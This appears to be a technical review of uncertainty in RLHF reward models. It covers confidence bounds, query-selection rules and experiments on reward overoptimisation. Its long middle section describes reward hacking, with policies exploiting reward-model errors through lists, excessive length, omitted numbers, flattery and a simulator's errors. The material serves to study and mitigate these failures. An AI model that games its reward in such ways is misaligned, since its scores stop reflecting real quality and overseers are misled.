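# Optimism when querying humans and pessimism when deploying: uncertainty in learned reward optimization

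## What are optimism and pessimism about a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write the goal as a formula. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of humour, where objective criteria are hard to state but a person can usually tell which of two jokes is funnier. RLHF first became popular for simulated robots and Atari games. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the current techniques for fine-tuning language models, alongside training on rewards that a program can verify.

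A reward model is trained on human judgements to predict how good a language model's response is. Those judgements cover only a tiny part of what the language model can write, and the predictions are unreliable for kinds of responses that people have rarely judged. Being optimistic about such a response means treating it as if its reward were at the high end of what the data allow, which is a reason to ask a human about it. Being pessimistic means treating it as if its reward were at the low end, which is a reason not to deploy it.

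### From comparisons to a trained policy

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, divide the standard process into four stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model with supervised learning, typically on examples of good answers. Second, they generate pairs of responses to the same prompt and show each pair to a person, the rater, who picks the better one. A response or pair shown to a rater is called a query. Third, the developers fit the reward model to the raters' choices. Fourth, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The language model in this last stage is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt some probability.

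The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. The reward function is trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response).

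Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. This matters for measuring uncertainty, because a common measure is how much several separately trained reward models disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, warns that such arbitrary constants can inflate the disagreement even where the models predict the same preferences. To counter this, it adds a training term that pulls each model's rewards towards zero.

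In the fourth stage, developers do not simply maximise the learned reward, because the policy could then drift to responses that score well only through the reward model's errors. They charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes each response than the reference policy does. The coefficient β sets the price. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: it gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

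Suppose that three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have estimated rewards of 1.0, 1.3 and 0.4. The optimal policy gives the second response a probability of 47% when β = 1 and 95% when β = 0.1. The KL penalty therefore limits how heavily the policy relies on the estimated rewards, but it treats an estimate based on a thousand comparisons the same as one based on none.

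### Lack of data and noise among raters

A model may predict that a rater will choose A over B half the time because many raters have judged such pairs and split evenly, or because nobody has judged such a pair. The first kind of uncertainty, which comes from noise or real disagreement among raters, is usually called aleatoric. The second kind, which comes from a lack of data, is called epistemic, and more labels could reduce it.

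*RewardUQ* gives the standard way to separate epistemic uncertainty from chance. The total variance of a label is the variance of the predicted probability across plausible reward models, which is the epistemic part, plus the variance due to chance under each model, averaged across the models. Suppose one reward model predicts that A wins with probability 0.9 and another, equally plausible, predicts 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 is epistemic. If both models predict 0.5, the average and the total are the same, but the epistemic part is zero.

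Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the only noise is in the rater's choice, which is random like the toss of a weighted coin. The reward is a fixed number, so any uncertainty about it is epistemic. Some researchers assume instead that the reward is also noisy. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a test of whether a reward model's uncertainty estimates reflect both kinds of uncertainty. The test reverses some training labels to imitate noise among raters and presents unfamiliar inputs to imitate lack of data. The paper's proposed model gave higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two kinds separately, using disagreement among several learned estimates of an action's value for epistemic uncertainty and the spread of several annotators' scores for noise.

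The distinction matters when choosing queries. Another label can settle a question that had no data, but it can do little where raters really disagree. A rule that sought out total uncertainty could therefore use many of its queries on matters of taste. Below, "uncertainty" without a qualifier means epistemic uncertainty.

### Upper and lower confidence bounds

An ordinary reward model returns a single number for each response, and as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, that number carries no information about its own reliability. Given some separate measure of uncertainty, one can define two bounds:

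upper confidence bound = estimated reward + k × uncertainty

lower confidence bound = estimated reward − k × uncertainty

The multiplier k sets how much weight the uncertainty gets. Optimism about a response means acting on the upper bound, and pessimism means acting on the lower bound.

The upper bound comes from the study of multi-armed bandits, where a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and must decide which to play next. The upper confidence bound algorithm plays the machine with the highest upper bound. In the version that Chen and colleagues present, the uncertainty term shrinks with the square root of the number of times the gambler has played that machine. A machine can have a high upper bound because it has paid well or because the gambler has hardly tried it, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) observes that either is a good reason to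 play it.

This optimism is safe because it corrects itself. Suppose that every true average lies between its bounds. The gambler plays the machine with the highest upper bound, so that bound is at least as high as the best machine's true average. The played machine therefore falls short of the best one by no more than the distance between its own two bounds. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives this as the central property of the algorithm. A play can fall far short of the best only if the gambler was very uncertain about the machine, and in that case the gambler also learns a good deal from it. Chen and colleagues show that the gambler will very probably abandon an inferior machine once the number of plays exceeds a quantity proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is the machine's shortfall from the best one.

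In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must choose a final policy using a fixed set of past data, and it cannot collect more to correct its mistakes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls optimism counterproductive in this setting because it favours actions for which there is little data, and the resulting policy fails on deployment.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward can go badly wrong even without a bonus for uncertainty. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, construct an example with 1,000 actions. One action succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 trials in the data. The other 999 each succeed 1% of the time and have one trial each. About ten of these bad actions will have succeeded on their only trial, giving them a perfect average, while the good action will almost certainly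 have failed at least once. The action with the highest observed average is therefore almost always a bad one. Picking the action with the highest lower bound on its success rate almost always avoids this mistake and selects the good action, because a single success supports only a very low bound.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace the failure to a dependence between the choice and the errors. Each estimate may be right on average, but the highest tends to be too high because taking the maximum favours overestimates, and the least-tested options have the largest errors. Their remedy is to subtract the exploration bonus that online learning adds. For a single choice, if the true rewards lie within their bounds, the chosen option is at least as good as its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The loss is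 therefore at most the distance between the best option's two bounds, however uncertain the bad options are. Under plain maximisation, the loss also depends on uncertainty about the bad options, and one badly overrated option is enough to make it large.

Buckman and colleagues also treat staying close to the policy that collected the data as a crude form of pessimism, with a trivial measure of uncertainty. The KL penalty in RLHF does much the same when the reference policy produced the responses being compared. It discourages unfamiliar responses whether or not the reward model can score them reliably.

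These guarantees depend on the bounds containing the true reward. Standard statistical methods provide such bounds for slot machines, but Mei and colleagues call them extremely difficult to construct for large neural networks. The bounds in most work on RLHF are estimates that are not guaranteed to contain the true reward.

### A bad query and a bad deployment

The slot-machine gambler learns and earns with the same action, so every experiment costs money. RLHF can separate the two by sending raters responses that users never see. If one of these responses is poor, it has used only one label, which was still worth collecting. A deployed policy repeats its mistake for everyone who sends a similar prompt, and in the simplest setup no label comes back to correct it. This difference in consequences is the main argument for using the upper bound to choose queries and the lower bound to choose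 what to deploy.

The three responses from the earlier calculation, now with uncertainties attached, show the effect. The bounds use a multiplier of 1.

| Response | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Plain maximisation would deploy B, which has the highest estimate. Developers who use the bounds instead send B to a rater, because it has the highest upper bound, and deploy A in the meantime, because it has the highest lower bound. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proposes this kind of cautious selection for best-of-N, the practice of sampling N responses and returning the one with the highest score.

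The decision to deploy A depends on the multiplier and the form of the penalty. If the multiplier is below about 0.43, B has the highest lower bound, so the cautious rule chooses B, as plain maximisation does. Hahami and colleagues derive a different penalty, assuming that the uncertainty about the reward follows a bell curve. They subtract the variance divided by 2β, where β is the KL coefficient. If the uncertainties in the table are standard deviations and β is 1, A still wins narrowly, scoring 0.995 to B's 0.98.

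Now suppose the developers show B next to A, and a careful rater correctly finds B bad. One comparison is weak evidence. The estimates imply that B would win 57% of the time, and the bounds allow anything from 35% to 77%, so a single loss is not very surprising. Suppose a few more labels agree and lower B's estimate to 0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.3, which puts its bounds at −0.1 and 0.5. A's lower bound of 0.9 now exceeds the upper bounds of both other responses, so no further query is needed to choose among the three. Even plain maximisation now deploys A, so a handful of labels has corrected the mistake before it reached any user.

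The query would have been just as useful if B had been good. If the labels had raised B's estimate to 1.5 and cut its uncertainty to 0.2, its lower bound would have been 1.3, and the cautious rule would have switched to B. A developer who also used the pessimistic lower bound to choose queries would have asked about A and deployed A, and might never have learned anything about B.

The example assumes that the separation also works beyond a table of three responses. In a larger setting, the reward model may not be uncertain where it is wrong, and the labels from optimistic queries have to improve a policy that avoids uncertain responses. The example also assumes that the rater is right. If B had fooled the rater too, the same labels would have raised B's estimated reward and reduced the uncertainty about it, and the lower bound would no longer have kept B from users.

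## Does reward hacking happen where the reward model is uncertain?

Reward hacking means scoring high on the reward model because of its errors, without being better by the true standard. A lower confidence bound prevents it only if the responses that the reward model overrates are also the ones with uncertain rewards. There are good statistical reasons to expect this, and several experiments fit it. But some well-documented hacks rely on errors that separately trained reward models share, which the usual measure of uncertainty, disagreement between such models, misses.

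### Why selection favours uncertain responses

Suppose 500 responses to a prompt are equally good. The reward model's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 for 495 of them and 2 for the other five, which are of an unfamiliar kind. The errors average zero in both groups, but the largest error averages about 1.5 among the 495 and about 2.3 among the five. Best-of-N therefore picks one of the five about 70% of the time, although they make up only 1% of the candidates.

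This does no harm if all the responses are equally good. But if each of the five is worse than the familiar responses by 1, one of them is still selected about 42% of the time, so the selected response is on average 0.42 worse than a familiar one. A response picked at random would be only 0.01 worse on average, so using the reward model is worse than not using it.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens as N grows. If the errors follow the same bell curve for every response, the expected true reward never falls, because a higher score is always evidence of higher quality. If very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, the top score eventually carries almost no information about quality, and the selected response is no better than a random one. Selection can become worse than random if the errors follow a bell curve that is widest for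 the worst responses. In one such simulation, the true reward fell by 1.94 from its peak, on a scale from about −1.73 to 1.73. A reward model that failed this way could still rank about 83% of pairs correctly. That accuracy is an average over all responses, whereas best-of-64 returns a response from the top-scoring 1% nearly half the time.

Reinforcement learning also favours overrated responses. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compares the best policy for the true reward with the best policy for a faulty one, under the same KL penalty. The faulty reward multiplies each response's probability by exp(error/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If the reward model overrates a response by 1, this factor is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. With a weak penalty,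 even a rare response can dominate the policy if the reward model overrates it enough.

### The rise and fall of true reward

The standard measurements of reward hacking come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimised against the smaller models, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

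The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the score from the small model kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Two formulas fitted the gold reward, measured from its starting value:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. Under the formula for best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline began at a greater distance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning worked like stopping the training early and did not raise the gold reward reached at a given distance, although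 Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They attribute the two parts of the curve to different kinds of error. If the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, part of every apparent gain is noise. With equal variances, half of the gain is real. This effect, which they call regressional Goodhart, makes the true reward rise less than the score but cannot make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, where optimisation moves the policy away from the reward model's training data and the learned pattern stops holding. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

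This explanation supports the premise, because epistemic uncertainty should flag errors far from the training data. However, the experiment did not measure uncertainty. The closest it came was varying the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, as expected if a lack of data were the cause. The relationship was less regular than the one with model size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the study did not identify an explicit scaling law for the amount of data.

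Gao and colleagues also used their fitted formula to estimate the benefit of fresh labels, but did not test the estimate. In their calculation, developers cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds, collecting new labels and training a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same, the final gold reward rises by b × d × log k. Fresh labels would thus offset the decline but not the loss in a from noise.

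The decline can also occur without a separate reward model. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, so the reward is implicit in the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

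The decline does not always occur, at least for moderate N. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses to each prompt, and checked whether the selected answers were correct. Failures among the top-scoring responses were rare, and all occurred in code generation. In a separate test with up to 256 answers to each mathematics problem, no reward model showed a clear decline when it received both the question and the answer. When the reward models received only the answer, one model's share of correct selections was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256 than at N = 4. This decline largely disappeared when Gui and colleagues kept a place for the question in the input but hid its content. This suggests that the unfamiliar format caused more of the decline than the missing information did, which again fits the premise.

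### Spurious rewards where data are missing

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) looked directly at learned rewards in places with few labels, using simulated environments where the true reward was known. In one, two rooms are joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The agent that generated the training data mostly stayed there, so few comparisons involved the outer room. The learned reward functions nevertheless gave some places in the outer room very high rewards, which McKinney and colleagues call reward delusions.

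The original agent behaved well despite these errors. To expose them, McKinney and colleagues froze the learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. With a single reward function, some new agents did better than the original, but nearly as many earned almost nothing. With the average of five reward functions, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The spurious peaks were in different places in each reward function, so averaging lowered them.

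McKinney and colleagues also trained HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Giving the data-collecting agent more training between rounds of labelling improved its own performance, but agents trained later on the learned reward did worse. The number of comparisons was the same, but they now came mostly from good behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward function had too little information about poor behaviour to guide an untrained agent. The effect did not appear in the two-room environment.

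Evidence from language models is similar. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a language model's next-token predictions to distinguish responses that resembled the reward model's training data from those that did not. In three training runs, the reward model agreed with a gold reward model on 72% to 76% of pairs of familiar responses, but on only 58% to 62% of pairs that included an unfamiliar one, where guessing would give 50%. The reward model therefore made more errors on pairs with unfamiliar responses, though it also got about a quarter of the familiar pairs wrong.

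### Errors that every reward model shares

In the two-room example, the reward functions made different mistakes, so their disagreement could have served as a warning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether this also holds for language models trained on human preferences. They used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, being a helpful assistant and writing factually consistent news summaries. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models of the same design with different random seeds. For each task, they then turned every model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

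The 25 reward models performed almost identically on data like their training data. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They diverged under optimisation. When two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks. During reinforcement learning, disagreement grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. These results support using disagreement between reward models as a sign of unreliable rewards.

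Averaging five reward models also improved the results. For best-of-N on Reddit summaries, the selected summary beat the initial policy's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that did not. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more reward hacking in the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

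They then looked for hacks that survived averaging, and found several in policies trained against ensembles with different pretraining seeds:

- The assistant increasingly wrote its answers as lists. The share of such answers rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% among both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries, but the policy's summaries were far longer than those.
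- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less specific.

The individual reward models rewarded the same changes, so disagreement between them did little to reveal reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Models with the same design and training data can all make the same mistake when they extrapolate beyond that data.

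Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved what a larger ensemble can achieve. Suppose the reward models are independent draws from one training process, and developers optimise a policy for their average. As the number of models n grows, the policy's expected true reward approaches that of a policy optimised for the average over infinitely many draws, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The policy becomes as good as one trained on the true reward if the errors average out to zero, but if the process has a bias, the policy converges to the one that is best under the biased reward.

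For example, suppose a response has a true reward of 0, and every reward model overrates it by 0.8, plus an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of five models is typically within 0.22 of 0.8, and the average of 100 models is typically within 0.05. Adding models therefore brings the average closer to 0.8 rather than to the true reward. Subtracting one standard deviation of disagreement would give a lower bound of about 0.3, which is still too high.

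The theorem is more informative about the limit than about small ensembles. The gap includes a constant that, in the worst case, grows exponentially as β falls, so we can't tell from 1/√n alone how well five models will do. The theorem also assumes independent draws, which makes the choice of pretraining important. Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model share its errors, and varying the pretraining makes some of these errors independent.

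Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement cannot reveal the bias. They split each model's error into a shared part and an individual part. With J models, the variance of the averaged error is the shared variance plus 1/J of the individual variance. The expected disagreement, measured as a variance, is (J − 1)/J times the individual variance, so it does not depend on the shared part. The table gives two examples for five models.

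| | Shared variance | Individual variance | Expected disagreement | Variance of averaged error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mostly shared errors | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |

The ensemble with mostly shared errors shows a tenth of the disagreement but has five times the error variance. No statistic computed from the scores can detect a shared error, because if every model overrates a response by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if the response were better by that amount. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a careful human judgement or a programmatic check.

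Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on school-level mathematics problems with checkable answers, selecting from 32 responses to each. An ensemble of five reward models overrated the selected answers less than single models did, and selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often. No other way of combining the five scores, including one that penalised disagreement, clearly beat the plain average. The test was hard for any method because the small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

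### Uncertain and confident errors

The evidence suggests two kinds of error, which need different remedies. An uncertain error is an overestimate with bounds wide enough that the lower bound is still modest, as with the spurious rewards in the outer room. A confident error is an overestimate with bounds too narrow to include the true reward.

In the earlier table of three responses, A had the highest lower bound, 0.9, and B had the highest upper bound, 2.1. We can add a confident error, a response D with an estimated reward of 1.6, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a true reward of 0.2. Its bounds are 1.5 and 1.7, so the cautious rule deploys D, the worst choice if the estimates for the others are roughly right. The optimistic rule first sends B to a rater. Once the labels have lowered B's upper bound to 0.5, D has the highest upper bound and goes to a rater next. Optimistic queries can therefore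 catch a confident error, because the upper bound includes the estimated reward. A rule that chose queries by uncertainty alone would be unlikely to pick D.

The cause of the error then determines whether the query helps. The reward models' bias toward lists had no basis in the labels, since lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Careful labels on answers with unnecessary lists could correct it. Here the data really was lacking, and the ensemble failed to detect this. Length is a mixed case because raters did prefer slightly longer summaries, and the reward models were right to learn this, but they extended the preference far beyond the lengths in the data.

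Flattery could be harder to correct. If raters tend to prefer responses that flatter them, more labels will make the reward model score flattery highly with less uncertainty. A measure of missing data can't detect this problem, because the error comes from the raters' preferences. A later section covers rater errors.

A preference for confident-sounding answers may be another persistent bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an adjustment to reward models that changed which response they preferred in 257 pairs from a benchmark. A language model rated how much uncertainty the responses expressed on a scale from 1 to 10, giving 3.29 to the newly preferred responses and 2.40 to those preferred before. The unadjusted models tended to favour the more confident answer in these pairs. However, uncertainty expressed in a response is different from uncertainty about its reward, and a reward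 model can assign low rewards to hedged responses with little uncertainty.

### How well uncertainty predicts errors

An early test found only a weak link between the disagreement within reward model ensembles and their errors. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained one reward model on a large set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, and compared the ensembles' disagreement with their errors. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Later results from Eisenstein and colleagues on pretraining seeds support this suspicion.

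Disagreement between reward models seems to be more strongly linked to low quality when responses are extreme. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on labels from a gold reward model, then measured how the disagreement between the two correlated with the gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses from the initial policy, so disagreement was practically useless as a sign of quality. It was −0.70 for responses from a policy trained to produce high disagreement, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in quality.

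The correlation of −0.70 shows that strong disagreement about a high-scoring response is a good reason for suspicion, but not that disagreement would catch most hacks. Bukharin and colleagues searched for responses that one reward model scored high and the other scored low, so they were unlikely to find hacks that both models scored high. Their measure also gave extra weight to a low score from the second model, and part of the correlation may simply reflect that this model was often right. Small differences in disagreement between ordinary responses seem to be mostly noise, and penalising them could make training worse.

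Better methods of estimating uncertainty have not answered this question. *RewardUQ* compared ensembles with several other methods on a standard benchmark, and none was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and models already tuned to score responses generally gave better results. Larger reward models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence. The predicted bounds were well calibrated on average, but the benchmark did not include responses that a policy had found by optimising against those reward models, so the models could still make large, confident errors on such responses.

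Another approach is to measure how far a response is from familiar ones, rather than how much reward models disagree about it. This could flag hacks that every model in an ensemble rewards. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to compress each response into a representation that keeps mainly the information relevant to preferences. They then measured how unusual each representation was relative to those of the initial policy's responses. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses were consistently outliers, while normal responses from the trained policies stayed close to the initial ones.

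These results are among the best evidence that hacking happens on unfamiliar responses, even when an ensemble would not detect it. However, Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify the hacked responses, so their test missed any hacks that also fooled GPT-4. Distance from the initial policy is also only a proxy for a lack of labels. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink with every label, but an unusual response remains distant even after raters have judged many like it, unless developers update the set of familiar responses.

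## How should the questions put to human raters be chosen?

Developers can generate far more comparisons than raters can judge, so they need an acquisition rule to decide which comparisons raters see. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, describes the general form of such a rule, which scores every available comparison and sends raters the one with the highest score. Optimistic rules give high scores to responses that might turn out to be the best, while information-seeking rules favor comparisons whose outcome is most uncertain, however poor the responses are.

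### How much one comparison can teach

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a response's length and the number of sources it cites, and that developers want to learn the weights. Statisticians measure what an observation contributes by its Fisher information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one comparison gives about a weight is

p × (1 − p) × (difference between the responses in that feature)²,

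where p is the probability that the first response wins. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 for evenly matched responses. If one response's reward is higher by 5, it wins 99.3% of the time and the factor is only 0.007. For the same difference in features, one even comparison is therefore worth about 38 of these lopsided ones.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds on this idea and treats near-ties as the most informative pairs. But two responses can also be nearly tied because they are nearly identical, in which case the difference in their features is close to zero and comparing them provides almost no information.

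The choice of rater also matters, because some raters are more reliable than others on a given topic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method that chooses the conversation and the annotator together to reduce the joint uncertainty about all the weights. The review warns that such designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model, though a neural network's features can change during training.

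Most of the rules below therefore use an ensemble, whose members represent different reward functions consistent with the data. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, propose an alternative that requires less computation. They track uncertainty about only a few combinations of the network's parameters and update it after each label with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for revising estimates as measurements arrive.

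### Seeking value and seeking information

The simplest optimistic rule computes an upper confidence bound for each response and sends the two highest to a rater. Double Thompson sampling applies a similar idea by picking an ensemble member at random and taking the response it scores highest. It then repeats this with another member, drawing again if the two responses are the same. A response is likely to reach a rater if many members rank it first, and has some chance if only a few do.

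The main information-seeking rule is often called infomax. Each ensemble member predicts the probability that the first response in a pair would win, and the rule selects the pair for which these predictions vary most. This variance is the epistemic part of the uncertainty about the label, so infomax avoids pairs that are unpredictable only because raters disagree. However, it does not account for whether either response could be the best.

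The difference shows up when some candidates are both unfamiliar and bad. Responses A, B and C from the first section have estimated rewards of 1.0, 1.3 and 0.4, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose there are also two unfamiliar responses, E and F, each with an estimate of −2 and an uncertainty of 1. Suppose also that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the uncertainties as their standard deviations.

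| Rule | What it looks for | Pair it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | The two highest upper bounds | A and B |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that might each be the best | A and B, about 99% of the time |
| Infomax | The most varied predictions of who wins | E and F |
| Near-tie | The smallest difference in estimated reward | E and F |

The predicted probability that E beats F has a standard deviation of about 0.26 across plausible reward functions, compared with 0.17 for B against A. Infomax therefore selects the comparison between E and F, two bad responses, although the answer would hardly ever change what developers deploy. In a real reward model the label could still be somewhat useful, because the model scores all responses with the same parameters, and what it learns about E may carry over to other responses.

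### Tests with simulated raters

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, compared these rules. For each prompt, the small language model Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate responses, and the acquisition rule picked two. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human rater, sampling its choice between the two from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The uncertainty came from an ensemble of ten small networks that took Gemini Nano's internal representation of a response as input. Gemini Nano itself stayed fixed. The researchers used best-of-100 with the learned reward to select a response, then measured how often the simulated rater preferred it to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

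Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that ordinary sampling reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to its choosing questions for information that does not help to find good responses. The best rule without uncertainty estimates, which favoured responses with high estimated rewards, also did worse than double Thompson sampling.

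Using uncertainty helped on one prompt, where the simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. Under both rules, the reward model at some point favoured the wrong response. With double Thompson sampling, the confidence interval still included the possibility that the other response was better, and further queries corrected the mistake, whereas the reward model never recovered under the rule that didn't use uncertainty.

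In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, reported a larger experiment from the same company, in which the policy also learned. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, simulated the raters. The algorithm worked through up to 200,000 prompts in batches of 64, repeating these steps:

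1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicts the winner of every possible pair, and the pair with the most varied predictions goes to the simulated rater.
3. The labels update the reward model and the ensemble.
4. The policy is adjusted towards responses that the updated reward model expects to win.

Each ensemble member adds the output of a trained network to that of a fixed random network. The random networks keep the members' predictions different where the labels don't constrain them. Together, the extra networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

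The selected pairs differed clearly in content. One prompt asked whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative. Among the candidate pairs, predictions varied most for "positive" and "Neutral" and least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A rater's choice between the last two would give almost no information about which answer is right.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the algorithm matched a standard offline method trained on 200,000. The offline method collected all its comparisons from the initial policy, then trained the reward model, then the policy. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore reflects both the choice of queries and continual updating. Asghari and colleagues also ran a version that updated continually but sent the rater two of the 16 responses chosen at random. It did much better than the offline method but worse than the full algorithm, so the choice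 of queries did contribute.

Continual updating also depended on a small change to the training signal. Training normally makes a response more likely if its predicted chance of winning exceeds one half, and less likely otherwise. Earlier versions of this method improved at first, then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every signal, which they call an affirmative nudge. This prevented the collapse without the performance loss caused by stopping early or learning more slowly.

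The paper's 1,000-fold reduction in labels is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after n labels with the curve 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b), where a and b are constants for each method. They projected that their algorithm with 1 million labels would match the offline method with 1 billion. No run used more than 200,000 labels, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data. The projected reduction also grows as a power of n, and a small error in either method's b would change it greatly.

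The algorithm chooses queries by the variance of the predictions, as infomax does, and trains the policy on the reward model's single best estimate. It is therefore neither optimistic nor pessimistic in the sense used here, although the paper calls efficient exploration a cornerstone of the path to safe superintelligence. The KL penalty ties the policy to a moving average of its own recent versions, which slows change but doesn't keep the policy near its starting point. The simulator that supplied the labels was also used to compute the final win rates, so if the policy had learned to exploit the simulator's errors, its measured performance would have gone up.

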